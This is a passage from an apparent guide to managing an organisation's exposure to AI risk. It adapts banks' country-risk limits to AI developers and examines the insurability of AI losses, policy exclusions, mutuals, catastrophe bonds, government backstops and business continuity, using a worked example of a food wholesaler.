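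The lessors' insurance eventually paid, but the ruling came more than three years after they lost the planes. AerCap took a $2.7 billion charge in the first quarter of 2022 but stayed in business through those years because only about 5% of its fleet by value had been in Russia. Its managers didn't need to foresee the war, because no single country had enough of the fleet for its loss to bankrupt the company.

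### A developer in place of a country

An exposed organisation can copy most of the bank's procedure by treating each AI developer, together with the government it answers to, as a country:

| Step | What a bank looks at | What an exposed organisation looks at |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | A government's ability and willingness to pay | A developer's safety practices and finances, and its government's attitude to foreign users |
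| Count exposure | Loans, and customers who trade with the country | Services that use the model directly or through a vendor |
| Set a limit | A share of capital | A share of each important service |
| Watch | Falling reserves, new exchange controls | New terms of service, proposed export rules |
| Provide | A reserve against bad loans | Cash for the days it takes to switch |
| Plan the exit | Shorter loans, a buyer for the local office | A tested second supplier and a copy of the company's own data |

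The comparison includes the government because of the sovereign ceiling. A company in a country with exchange controls may have the money it owes but not be allowed to send it abroad. Similarly, an AI developer may be solvent, well run and willing to serve a British customer but still have to stop if its government orders it to, so its service abroad can't be more reliable than its government's permission.

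The closest AI equivalent to a freeze on payments is losing access to a model because of someone's decision. Accidental outages are a separate problem, which organisations handle through business continuity. Organisations have already lost access through such decisions in several ways.

The developer may withdraw access for commercial reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that it had been selling to Windsurf, a maker of programming tools. Windsurf's chief executive said the company got less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf at the time, so Anthropic had an obvious reason not to supply it.

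The developer may also hold a model back because it is dangerous. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld from general sale Claude Mythos Preview, the model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws. It gave the model to a selected group of organisations so that they could repair their software first. This was probably the right decision, but a food wholesaler outside the group had to wait for its suppliers to pass on the repairs.

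Governments can also interrupt access to AI models. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop two restrictions on military use. A federal judge put the order on hold the following month. Later that year customers lost and then regained access to Fable and Mythos, a gap that a second American developer would have covered. A customer's own government can also cause an interruption. In the spring of 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the Italian data-protection authority objected to how it handled personal data.

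In these cases customers either got their access back or had somewhere else to go, so they are closer to a bank holiday than to a default. The OCC notes that a government in a banking crisis may close the banks, usually for between a day and a week. The loss of access in Italy lasted longer, at four weeks, but a business with another way of working could have got through it.

### Ratings of AI developers

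The closest substitute for a bank's country grade is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. A panel of outside experts grades developers on areas including how they assess risks and what they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, the panel gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. It gave no developer better than a D for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

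A purchasing manager would be mistaken to treat these grades as a guide to which supplier is safest for the company, because they measure how carefully a developer works, and a careful developer may be quicker to withhold or withdraw a model. Anthropic shared the top grade in that index and, a few months later, kept Mythos Preview off the market. Organisations that want steady access should, to some extent, prefer different developers from organisations that want to avoid catastrophe. The wholesaler wants both, so it needs two grades for each developer.

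The access grade is easier to produce. The wholesaler can ask how much notice the contract promises, whether the developer has cut off customers before, and whether its government has restricted exports of similar technology. Conventional credit ratings help with another part of the grade, the risk that a supplier will run out of money. The Next Web's *An AI correction is now a top global credit risk, Fitch says* reports that S&P cut the cloud company Oracle to BBB–, one notch above junk, as data-centre costs used up its cash.

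The safety grade shares some problems with country ratings and has others of its own. The big credit agencies earn most of their money from the borrowers they rate, and critics suspect this makes them too generous. The Future of Life Institute has the opposite incentive, since alarming grades support its campaign. Outside assessors also rely largely on what developers publish, so three assessments that agreed would be no more independent of one another than three ratings of an EU government.

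The biggest problem is that the wholesaler can do nothing useful with a low safety grade. A bank that marks down a country can stop lending there, so it loses little if the country defaults. But if the wholesaler refuses to buy from a careless developer, criminals can still use that developer's model to attack the wholesaler. Developers' safety grades are useful evidence for lawmakers and very large customers, but for most exposed organisations, only the access grade should affect a purchase.

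### A 30% limit for the wholesaler

Suppose the wholesaler's board decides that no AI developer may carry more than 30% of its orders. The company can meet the limit with the split from the earlier concentration measure, in which two developers carry 30% each and the order desk takes 40%. If one developer withdraws its model, the company keeps £140,000 (70%) of its daily margin and, after fixed costs, loses £10,000 a day instead of £70,000.

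| What happens | Daily loss without the limit | Daily loss with it | How long £12m lasts, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer withdraws its model | £70,000 | £10,000 | 171 days; 1,200 days |
| One government cuts off both developers | £70,000 | £70,000 | 171 days; 171 days |
| The cloud company that both use stops serving them | £70,000 | £70,000 | 171 days; 171 days |
| Restaurants close and 70% of orders disappear | £90,000 | £90,000 | 133 days; 133 days |

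The "without" figures assume that the single developer is the one affected. They also assume that no customer switches to the telephone, so the real losses would probably be smaller.

The limit protects very well against the first event but not at all against the others. The second event is like a regional crisis, which a bank would answer with a regional limit. For the wholesaler, this means a cap on all developers subject to one government, which is hard to keep to when the three largest are all American. The software vendor could get round this by using a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and running a copy on computers in Britain. The developer can't withdraw a copy that is already running. A government could still make it illegal to use, and the vendor would have to test whether it reads orders as accurately as the current model.

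Thirty per cent is a slightly odd limit, because the reverse stress test showed that the company breaks even with a quarter of its orders gone. A limit of 25% would let it lose any one developer without touching its reserves, but it would need a third developer, or a desk that takes half of all orders. The difference is £10,000 a day during an event that may never happen, so the board could reasonably decide that a third supplier isn't worth the trouble. It matters more that the board worked the limit out from the company's own accounts, because a limit copied from a bank wouldn't reflect what a wholesaler can lose.

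If switching to another supplier takes 30 days, the company should keep £2.1m to cover the switch without the limit, but only £300,000 with the limit. This reserve has to be cash, not undrawn credit. The finance director should set the limit, because the operations manager who chose the software will want to raise it.

The company can also decide in advance how to respond to the warning signs in its "rationed AI" scenario. A developer goes on the watch list if it changes its terms for British customers or if its government proposes export rules for AI models. If the export rules pass, the limit for developers in that country falls within a month from 30% each to 30% combined. The board then doesn't have to argue about whether a particular warning is serious, the kind of argument that kept some companies in Russia too long.

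### Governments as borrowers

Governments of smaller countries are exposed organisations too, and they see the practice differently because the agencies rate them. An AI shock could affect them through their lenders as well as their economies.

In its outlook for the third quarter of 2026, Fitch named a possible fall in AI markets as one of the biggest global credit risks. The Next Web reports that American companies issued 26% more bonds in the first half of 2026 than a year before, and that six of them, including Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle, sold about $182 billion in total. Fitch thinks a modest fall would do limited damage but a large, long one could spread. It has also warned that AI could weaken employment and erode the tax base of developed economies, even while raising productivity.

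Moody's made a related argument in February. Bove (2026) reports in *Before AI gains materialize* that the agency expects AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.5% a year across 106 countries, but expects governments to face the costs first. They will have to pay for stronger electricity grids and retraining, while revenue from taxes on work may fall by more than revenue from other taxes rises.

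For example, if a government collects taxes on wages worth 20% of GDP and total wages fall by a tenth, it loses 2% of GDP a year. Moody's, citing International Monetary Fund (IMF) figures, thinks AI could help countries with weak tax enforcement collect up to 1.3% of GDP more in tax. Such a country would still be short by at least 0.7% of GDP, before paying any unemployment benefits.

Some governments are deliberately increasing their exposure. Qatar's state investment fund has announced a $20 billion data-centre project, equal to 9% of the country's GDP. Moody's calls the risk to public finances from such debt-funded projects "indirect but potentially material". A finance ministry could apply the banker's rule to itself and cap state-backed AI investment as a share of GDP, to limit its investment losses in a crash that would also reduce tax revenue.

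A small government should also expect the agencies to react more strongly to its troubles than to those of rich countries, as they did in 2020. This would raise its borrowing costs. Afonso and colleagues found that when an agency rated a euro-area government one notch higher than its economic data implied, the government's interest rate relative to Germany's was about half a percentage point lower, and the effect was stronger for heavily indebted countries. If the same held in reverse, a government with debt equal to its GDP would pay about 0.5% of GDP more in interest each year for each notch it lost, once it had replaced all of its old debt. The finding is an association and covers only the euro area, but it suggests that a ministry should borrow for longer periods while its rating is good, so that less of its debt falls due in the year of a shock.

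### Where the comparison fails

Bankers can check their grades against a history of defaults. Loussouarn and Vasse had 51 defaults to work with and still hesitated to compare regions. No frontier AI developer has caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate how often developers graded C+ cause one within five years. Developers' grades could be checked this way only after catastrophes had happened.

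Bankers can also read the market's opinion from prices. If there is a probability p that political trouble wipes out an investment in the next year, Bekaert and colleagues show that the investor needs an extra return of

p ÷ (1 − p)

to compensate. At a 10% chance, this is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 11.1%. They estimate the extra return from the interest that governments pay on their dollar bonds, about a third of which, above what the US pays, reflects political risk. No comparable bond exists whose price would reveal the chance that a developer withdraws its model or loses control of it. A lender also collects the extra return while it waits. The wholesaler gets cheaper order-taking in exchange for relying on a developer, but nobody pays it anything for the risk of an AI-designed disease.

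A bank that leaves one country can put its money in another. Norway's sovereign wealth fund expects such moves to soften even a government-debt crisis. *NBIM quantifies the portfolio threat of economic fragmentation* reports that if the crisis stayed in one region, some other markets might gain as investors moved their money there. An organisation that loses one AI provider can likewise switch to another that is still working. After a catastrophe that shut down power or spread a disease across borders, it would have no comparable safe alternative.

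Sovereign lending also has a rescue system, though it is slow and incomplete. The IMF lends to governments that can't borrow elsewhere, and creditors form committees to negotiate how much a defaulting country will pay. A scheme that the IMF, the World Bank and a group of creditor governments launched in 1996 cancelled more than $76 billion of debt for 37 poor countries. Private lenders mostly stayed out, but at least somebody organised the talks. Customers who lose access to an AI model have no such committee, and no institution has a duty to keep the model running for them. Trade associations could partly fill this gap by negotiating one clause for all their members, such as 90 days of continued service after a developer decides to withdraw a model. The clause would bind the developer, but a government order would override it.

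A plan that relies on leaving after a warning is likely to fail because there is too little time. The lessors had 14 days before the export ban and still lost most of their planes. Windsurf had less than five days, and a government order could take effect in hours. An exposure limit doesn't depend on leaving, because the organisation already has most of its business elsewhere when the event happens.

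Of the six assumptions, a limit doesn't need a known frequency or usable warning. It doesn't need an exact figure for the loss either, as long as the organisation assumes it will lose everything under the limit. It does need the rest of the business to be somewhere unaffected. For the loss of one developer, this holds if the organisation has checked the clouds and governments its suppliers depend on. For a societal-scale loss it mostly doesn't. Even if an organisation had put 30% of its orders with each of two developers, the same disaster would affect both developers and its telephone customers.

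## Insurance

An exposure limit reduces a possible loss, and insurance covers part of what is left. The buyer pays a yearly premium. If a covered loss occurs, the buyer pays the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. AI risk is hard to insure because a large share of an insurer's customers could claim in the same week.

### How pooling works

Suppose 1,000 wholesalers each have a 1% chance a year of suffering the £5.7m attack from the stress test. An insurer covering them all should expect ten claims in an average year, costing £57m, or £57,000 per company. If the attacks are unrelated, it would receive more than 20 claims in a year less than once in 500 years. It can therefore operate with £114m, enough to pay 20 claims, with half from premiums and half from its owners. If the owners want a 5% return for risking their £57m, that adds £2,850 to each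 premium.

If all 1,000 companies used the same ordering software, the 1% could be the chance that a flaw in it lets attackers into every company at once. Losses would still average £57m a year, but they would be zero in most years and £5.7bn in a year when the attack happened. The insurer's owners would have to put up more than £5.6bn, and the same 5% return would add about £282,000 to each premium. Each wholesaler would pay about £339,000 a year to cover an average loss of £57,000. If it saved the £339,000 a year instead, it would have £5.7m in 17 years.

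Insurers reduce this problem by buying cover from reinsurers, which spread risks around the world. A reinsurer can offset losses from a hurricane in Florida with premiums from Japan in a year with few earthquakes. Spreading risk helps less with AI, because companies in Florida and Japan rely on the same few developers.

### What makes a risk insurable

In 1982 Baruch Berliner listed eight conditions that make a risk insurable. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses them into six. The table shows how the paper applies these six to hallucination, where a company's chatbot states something false, and to the failure of a model that many companies share.

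| Condition | False answers from a chatbot | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| The loss happens at random | Met | Met |
| The insurer can estimate how likely and how large it is | Met | Partly met |
| Customers' losses are independent of one another | Met | Broken |
| The largest possible loss has a bound | Met | Broken |
| There is a price that both sides will accept | Met | Broken |
| Customers don't cause the loss on purpose, or grow careless because they have insurance | Met | Met |

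The risk of a shared model failing easily meets the last condition, since nothing a wholesaler does can make a developer's model fail. Developers publish records of their outages, which give insurers a little data for estimating the risk. The risk fails three conditions, all because one fault affects every customer that uses the model. The total loss grows with the number of customers, and nobody would pay a premium large enough to cover it.

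The assessment of false answers is a little too optimistic, because one company's chatbot errors are independent of another's only while the underlying model's behaviour stays the same. An update like the one that made GPT-4o too agreeable could increase errors at every company using the model at the same time.

The Geneva Association, an insurer-funded research body, assessed generative AI as a whole and was more pessimistic. The main obstacles it found were the largest possible loss, the average loss, and customers knowing far more than insurers about the AI they use. Underwriters may not realise how little they know. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five said it had mature controls over AI agents. "Adequate" is a lower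 bar than "mature", so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

A disease designed with AI would break the same three conditions as a shared model's failure. It would also break the condition that insurers can estimate a loss's likelihood and size, because they have no past cases to work from.

### Whose AI, and whose loss

People who ask whether AI risk is insurable often confuse harm that a company's own AI does to others with harm that somebody else's AI does to the company. If a food wholesaler's AI ordering software misses a note about a nut allergy and a care-home resident falls ill, the resident's family may sue, and a liability policy would pay the damages. If criminals use an AI model to lock the wholesaler's computers, the wholesaler has nobody to compensate and needs a policy that pays for its own losses.

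Most of the new AI insurance policies, and the best-known exclusions, concern liability. An exposed organisation has more reason to worry about its own losses than about claims against it, because an AI catastrophe would mostly cause losses of that kind.

The insurer AXA XL published four AI loss scenarios in September 2026, which Hinton (2026), in *One AI Failure, Four Policies*, describes: a payment fraud using a faked voice or video, a data breach, a defective AI output that harms a third party, and an outage at a critical AI provider. Three of the four could cost the wholesaler its own money. AXA XL wrote that each scenario engages different policies but did not publish which policy would pay for which. The wholesaler's six routes of harm are just as scattered:

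| Route | Policy that might pay | Usual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Failure of AI services | Cyber policy that includes suppliers' failures | A much lower limit for suppliers, or an exclusion for AI developers |
| AI-assisted attack | Cyber policy; crime policy for fraudulent payments | Large state-backed attacks |
| Falling markets and credit | None | No ordinary policy replaces a cancelled credit line |
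| Loss of customers or work | Trade credit insurance, for invoices customers can't pay | The insurer can stop covering new sales to a weak customer; nothing replaces lost future sales |
| Breakdown of infrastructure or public health | Property and business interruption cover | Usually requires physical damage; disease and grid failure are common exclusions |
| Emergency government action | Business interruption cover with an extension for official closures | A short list of causes and a low limit |

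None of the policies in the table covers a general fall in demand, which was among the most worrying results of the company's reverse stress test.

### The market in 2026

Most cover for AI losses today is silent coverage, meaning that the policy neither names AI nor excludes it. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in such policies as of March 2026. Silent coverage can help victims. For example, if a logistics platform fails and disrupts a supply chain, a cyber or property policy may cover the loss, according to the law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage*. In Britain, an underwriting director at the International Underwriting Association told a conference in June that common clauses in cyber policies could cover AI risks by accident, while explicit cover remained hard to find (Insurance Times, 2026).

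Leung and colleagues tried to map the whole market by crossing 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, which gives 1,430 combinations. Three people coded each one from public documents. In 969 combinations they found no public position. In the other 461, insurers advertised cover in 53%, were silent in 28% and excluded the threat in 20%. The paper sorts the threats into four tiers:

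- Insurers openly cover some threats, such as false answers, copyright claims and models that become less accurate over time.
- Some depend on silent coverage, such as staff using AI tools that their employer hasn't approved.
- Insurers actively exclude others, although many of these are insurable elsewhere.
- A few are outside what private insurance normally does, and the shared model's failure is the one the paper considers a new problem for insurance.

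The 53% is an upper limit, because the coders counted a threat as covered if an insurer's marketing named it, and the contract may not cover it. The count also gives a start-up's niche product the same weight as the standard cyber policy that thousands of companies hold, so advertised cover can rank first in the table while nearly all exposure remains silent. Insurers also don't seem to concentrate on the most frequent threats. A companion paper compared the map with 3,054 recorded incidents. Seven products covered models losing accuracy, which had no recorded incidents, while three covered fraud with faked voices or video, recently the most frequent threat. But incident reports favour what journalists notice, and journalists seldom cover models that slowly get worse.

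#### The American exclusions

Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for generative AI to general liability policies, which pay when a business injures somebody or damages their property. Verisk, which writes standard forms for insurers, drafted three. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes them. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes harms such as libel, when they arise from generative AI. A narrower one excludes only personal and advertising injury, and another applies to cover for products and finished work.

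These forms apply only to liability insurance, so they don't change a company's cyber, property or crime policies. They are also optional. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that a review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, and that large insurers including Chubb, Travelers and AIG had filed to use the forms or their own versions. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, so the records don't show how many policies contain one. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that no admitted insurer sells a product that replaces the lost cover. Admitted insurers have a state licence, and a state fund usually protects their customers if they fail.

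According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the exclusions define generative AI broadly, as any machine-learning system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. The exclusions depend on whether the loss is connected with AI, so if a supplier's AI tool printed the wrong allergy label, an insurer could try to use them against a wholesaler that had no AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley goes further with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, which applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". Directors whom shareholders sued for failing to prepare for an AI-assisted attack might have no cover.

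No leading court case has settled how far these clauses reach. Jones Day expects courts to read exclusions narrowly, as they traditionally do, though the firm represents policyholders, who benefit from narrow readings. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Cover can also shrink without an explicit exclusion. The law firm Fenwick points to revised definitions and changed application questions, so the wholesaler's broker should compare all the new wording with last year's.

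#### Policies that name AI

There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI. Armilla, a specialist firm, offers up to $25m of cover, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50m. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that AI vendors give their customers about a model's performance. Testudo, which sells through Lloyd's, designed a policy for companies that build a vendor's AI into their own work. The policy covers injuries, financial losses to others, and copyright and libel claims that arise from the AI's output.

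A policy like Testudo's would suit the wholesaler's nut-allergy problem but wouldn't help with locked computers or closed restaurants. Leung and colleagues found no product that covered losses spreading across many insurers' customers when a shared model fails. Two AI policies and the standard cyber policy neither expressly covered nor excluded a single customer's claim after such a failure.

### Why insurers avoid developers' failures

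Insurers call the build-up of correlated losses "accumulation". An insurer with 10,000 customers, each with a £5m limit, has promised to pay up to £50bn. It can bear that exposure if fires and thefts affect only a few customers a year, but a failure at one AI developer could bring thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from the failure of upstream model providers for now. They report that insurers already control this risk with such exclusions and with limits in the tens of millions of dollars.

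Insurers cover hurricanes, which also cause correlated losses, but a hurricane has a path and a wind speed, and insurers know where the houses are. Leung and colleagues note that a model's failure has no agreed measure of severity. Insurers also often don't know which customers depend on which model. Spreading customers over several developers helps only partly. Rosanes (2026), in *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent*, reports the same warning in research from the insurer Zurich and the University of St Gallen. In November, Visavadia (2026) reported in *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* that the broker Aon had raised the danger of systemic losses from failures at major technology companies.

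An exclusion of this kind is hard to apply. Suppose the wholesaler's software orders 9,000 kilos of butter instead of 900. The developer's model may have misread the message, or the vendor may have set up the software badly. Without detailed logs nobody can tell which, and the wholesaler and its insurer may spend a year arguing. English courts generally expect the insurer to prove that an exclusion applies, which helps the wholesaler, but the wholesaler should still ask its vendor to keep the logs.

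### How much insurers can pay

Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cover losses up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though losses that large would strain them. Only governments could supply most of the money for larger losses. Claims of £5m each from about 4,500 companies would total about $30 billion, and one bad fault in widely used software could affect that many.

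A limit in the tens of billions is compatible with the more than $100 billion that insurers have paid for natural disasters in each of several recent years. Those payments covered many separate events, for which insurers had charged premiums and bought reinsurance over decades. Cyber insurance is much smaller, with premiums of roughly $15 billion a year worldwide, so claims of $30 billion would use up two years of premiums. Silent coverage brings in no extra premium for AI.

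The paper's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some people in the industry question whether the warnings are overstated for that reason. AIUC gains if companies distrust their old policies, so the warnings about silent coverage deserve more suspicion than the capacity figure, which describes losses that AIUC and its competitors can't insure.

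British regulators have tested whether insurers could pay after several shocks at once. KPMG (2026) describes a three-week exercise in May in which insurers had to respond to cyber disruption, natural disasters and a market downturn as they unfolded. In *PRA's Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026), Lloyd's took the results as a sign of its market's resilience. Lloyd's has an interest in that reading, but the combination of shocks is a fair match for an AI-assisted attack during an AI bust. The exercise gives the wholesaler some reason to expect its insurer to survive a sector-wide loss.

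### After a disaster, the exclusions

When terrorists attacked on 11 September 2001, most insurance policies neither named nor excluded terrorism. Trout and colleagues put the property losses at $42 billion in today's money. Within days, aviation insurers gave a week's notice that they would cut cover for war and terrorism, and governments had to take on the risk. Reinsurers left terrorism out of most contracts they renewed in January 2002, so insurers stopped covering it too. Congress did not create a government backstop for terrorism insurance until November 2002.

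Victims who had insurance also had to argue over how much they were owed. The leaseholder of the World Trade Center was insured for about $3.5 billion per event and claimed twice, arguing that two planes were two events. The last insurers settled in 2007, bringing the total payout to about $4.6 billion. The same question will arise for AI. If an attacker uses one AI model to break into the wholesaler's systems in March and again in April, the insurer may call it one event and apply the limit once.

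The closest precedent for AI is NotPetya, malware that spread in June 2017 from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion on its property policies, and the food company Mondelez claimed about $100 million on its own. Insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded acts of war. Zurich settled with Mondelez in 2022. New Jersey courts twice sided with Merck, ruling that the exclusion was about conventional warfare, and Merck's remaining insurers settled in January 2024.

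Lloyd's changed its rules while those cases were running. From 2020, its insurers had to make clear whether property policies covered cyberattacks. From the end of March 2023, most separate cyber policies also had to exclude war and any state-backed attack that significantly damages a country's ability to function. A wholesaler is still covered if a state-backed gang locks its computers, but its claim would probably fail if the gang shut down a country's payments and power, so the clause excludes the largest losses. An attack by an AI agent that nobody was steering might fall outside the exclusion because no state backed it, but no court has considered such a case.

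Insurers refused to pay small businesses for losses from the Covid-19 closures, but in January 2021 the UK Supreme Court decided that many of the businesses' policies covered those losses. Insurers then added exclusions for disease. In March 2026, during the war between the United States and Iran, marine insurers withdrew war-risk cover for the Strait of Hormuz.

In 2001, 2017 and 2020, insurers paid many of the first victims, often late, under policies written without the danger in mind, then added exclusions that left later victims uncovered. With AI, insurers are adding exclusions before any disaster, so the first victims may have less silent coverage to rely on. Swift (2026), in *Large losses likely before AI becomes stand-alone insurance class*, still expects existing products to absorb a few large AI losses. The wholesaler shouldn't trade a policy that doesn't mention AI for one that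 clearly excludes it just to save a little on the premium. If its insurer offers to keep the wording unchanged for two or three years, that is worth paying something for.

### Mutuals, catastrophe bonds and governments

If ordinary insurers won't cover a risk, companies can insure one another through a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. Large American companies did this in the mid-1980s. Liability cover had become scarce, partly because courts had widened what businesses could be liable for. One of the insurers they founded, XL, is now part of AXA and published the four AI scenarios.

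Suppose 200 food wholesalers each pay £60,000 a year into a mutual that covers £5m of the £5.7m each would lose in a cyberattack. The mutual collects £12m a year. If each member has a 1% chance of being attacked in a year, it expects two claims, totalling £10m. This works as long as attacks on members are independent of each other. If an attack through shared software hits 50 members in the first year, they claim £250m and get about £240,000 each. A mutual of companies with different software and customers would cope better, but members of a trade association tend to be similar.

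Trout and colleagues propose a mutual insurer for AI developers, modelled on one that American nuclear power companies own. Members of the nuclear mutual share the cost of an accident, so they have a reason to police one another. The proposal is a promising way to make developers safer. But an exposed organisation wouldn't be a member, and would be paid only if it could win a claim against a developer.

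Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors buy a bond that pays a high rate of interest, and a trust holds their money. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes to the insurer that issued the bond, and the investors lose it. Because the cash is already in the trust, this solves the problem of an insurer that can't pay. The weakness is that the definition can leave out some disasters. A bond that pays when an AI developer is offline for 72 hours would pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave wrong answers for a week. Leung and colleagues think such bonds haven't appeared for AI because nobody has agreed on a trigger that matches insured losses. Even in cyber insurance, bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover.

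Governments are the remaining source of money for the largest losses. The three main models share the cost differently:

| Scheme | Who pays |
|---|---|
| American nuclear accidents (Price-Anderson Act) | Insurers pay about the first $500 million, nuclear companies together the next $13 billion, and the government above that |
| American terrorism programme | Each insurer pays a deductible, then the government pays 80% of the rest, until insured losses reach $100 billion |
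| British terrorism pool (Pool Re) | Insurers pay into a shared fund, and the Treasury lends to it if the money runs out |

The nuclear model would be best for victims of an AI accident, because they could collect even if the company that caused it were bankrupt. But it may work less well for AI than for reactors, because a disaster at one developer would probably lower the share prices of the others, who would then have to pay when they were poorest. Trout and colleagues also cite evidence that the American terrorism insurance programme makes insurers less careful because it charges them nothing in advance.

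The two terrorism schemes might pay for a terrorist attack that used AI, but not for an accident or an AI system out of control. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a layered backstop like the nuclear one for catastrophic AI losses. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to be the last of six possible structures to form, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. A small country could join its neighbours in a regional pool, but one AI disaster might hit them all.

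### Could the developer pay its victims?

Victims of a disaster caused by an AI developer could try to sue, but a wholesaler in England that had only lost sales would struggle to win damages. English courts generally refuse to make a careless stranger pay for lost sales alone. In Spartan Steel (1973), contractors had carelessly cut a factory's power cable. The Court of Appeal allowed damages for the metal spoiled in the furnace, but not for the batches the factory couldn't start while the power was off. The wholesaler could claim under its contract with its software vendor, but such contracts usually cap what the vendor owes, often at a year's fees.

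Winning a claim against a developer might not help much. According to CSIS, OpenAI's insurance is reportedly capped at about $300 million, and Anthropic is paying a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. If a disaster did $100 billion of damage and the victims divided $300 million in proportion to their losses, the wholesaler would get about £17,000 for its £5.7m loss. Developers have other assets, but much of a developer's value is the profit that investors expect it to make, and a disaster would destroy a lot of that. When the Californian electricity company PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires that its equipment had started, it agreed to pay victims $13.5 billion, half of it in its own shares. The wholesaler should count damages from a developer as zero in its plans.

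### The wholesaler's claim

Suppose the wholesaler has a cyber policy with a limit of £5m and a deductible of £0.5m. The insurer pays the loss minus the deductible, up to the limit. For the £5.7m attack, the loss after the deductible is £5.2m, so the insurer pays £5m and the company bears £0.7m.

| Event | Loss | Insurer pays | Left with the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-day attack | £5.7m | £5.0m | £0.7m |
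| 60-day attack | £8.4m | £5.0m | £3.4m |
| AI provider stops for 30 days, and the policy caps suppliers' failures at £0.5m | £2.1m | £0.5m | £1.6m |
| 30-day attack to which an exclusion applies | £5.7m | Nothing | £5.7m |

If the company's lawyer thinks there is a one-in-five chance that an exclusion applies, the £5m of cover is worth £4m on average. That average is useful for comparing policies, but the insurer will pay either £5m or nothing, so the board should make sure the company could survive without a payout.

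Insurers also pay late. Since 2017, English law has required them to pay within a reasonable time, but that includes time to investigate, and a large cyber claim can easily take months. The lessors' claims for the aircraft stranded in Russia took more than three years. The wholesaler would earn back £5.7m in 114 days of normal profit, so the insurer's payment could arrive after the company had recovered. The delay is most dangerous if there is a second attack. After two £5.7m losses and no payment, the company would have £0.6m left. If the insurer had already paid for the first, the company would have £5.6m, which is above the £4.5m pass mark. The policy probably wouldn't pay for the second attack, because the limit usually applies to all claims in a year.

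Before renewal, the company should ask its broker to answer these questions in writing. Does the policy cover a failure at a supplier's supplier, such as the AI developer behind the ordering software? Who decides whether a government was behind an attack? Does any definition of AI in the policy include ordinary software? Will the insurer make part payments within 30 days? Jones Day suggests asking insurers to remove vague phrases such as "arising out of" AI, and to keep cover where the use of AI was incidental. A small buyer may not get those changes, but a broker that arranges cover for hundreds of wholesalers might.

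### What insurance takes for granted

Insurance depends more than any other practice on the helper, in this case the insurer, being unharmed. Insurers are usually unharmed when a single organisation suffers a loss, and probably after most sector-wide losses. In a societal-scale loss, the insurer faces claims from everywhere while its investments fall. The buyer can do little about this except choose a strong insurer and split its policies between insurers.

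The insurer also needs some idea of how often losses happen and how big they can get, though it can sometimes manage with little data. Trout and colleagues point out that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating the risk of accidents remarkably accurately, despite having seen very few, because their engineers inspected the plants. Testing AI systems could similarly help insurers rate the risk from a company's own chatbot, but they can't yet use it to estimate how often somebody will use a model to design a disease.

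A policy bought in advance can cover a disaster that comes without warning. But most policies last only a year, so insurers can act on a warning before renewing them. If evidence of a dangerous new model appears in June and the policy renews in September, the insurer may withdraw cover just when the buyer has more reason to want it. Insurance also can't replace a cash reserve, because the buyer has to survive until the insurer pays.

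An insurance payout only helps if the organisation can buy what it needs to recover. If the same attack has hit thousands of companies and every security specialist is busy, a full payout won't bring one any sooner.

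## Business continuity

After a large attack, an organisation may have the money to recover but find nobody free to do the repairs. Business continuity planning covers the wait for repairs, when customers still need the service. The planner prepares another way to do the essential work, usually at lower volume, and staff practise it in advance.

### From a list of services to a drill

The international standard is ISO 22301, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2012 and revised in 2019. In outline, a company that follows it does this:

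1. It ranks its services by how quickly the harm grows once each one stops.
2. It sets two times for each service: the point at which the damage becomes unacceptable, and an earlier target for getting the service going again.
3. It works out the fewest people, systems and supplies that would keep the service at a tolerable level.
4. It prepares fallbacks that need no more than that.
5. It exercises them.
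6. It corrects the plan after every exercise and real incident, and whenever the business changes.

An auditor can certify a company against the standard, but the certificate mostly shows that the company follows the process and doesn't prove that its fallbacks work.

The wholesaler already has a list of services from its map, so it can go straight to the times and the minimum needs:

| Service | Longest acceptable stop | Fewest things it needs | Fallback |
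|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | 4 hours | 17 people, telephones, prices, a stock list | Printed standing orders; sales and accounts staff on the telephones |
| Keeping food cold | 4 hours | Power and an engineer | The company's own generator and diesel |
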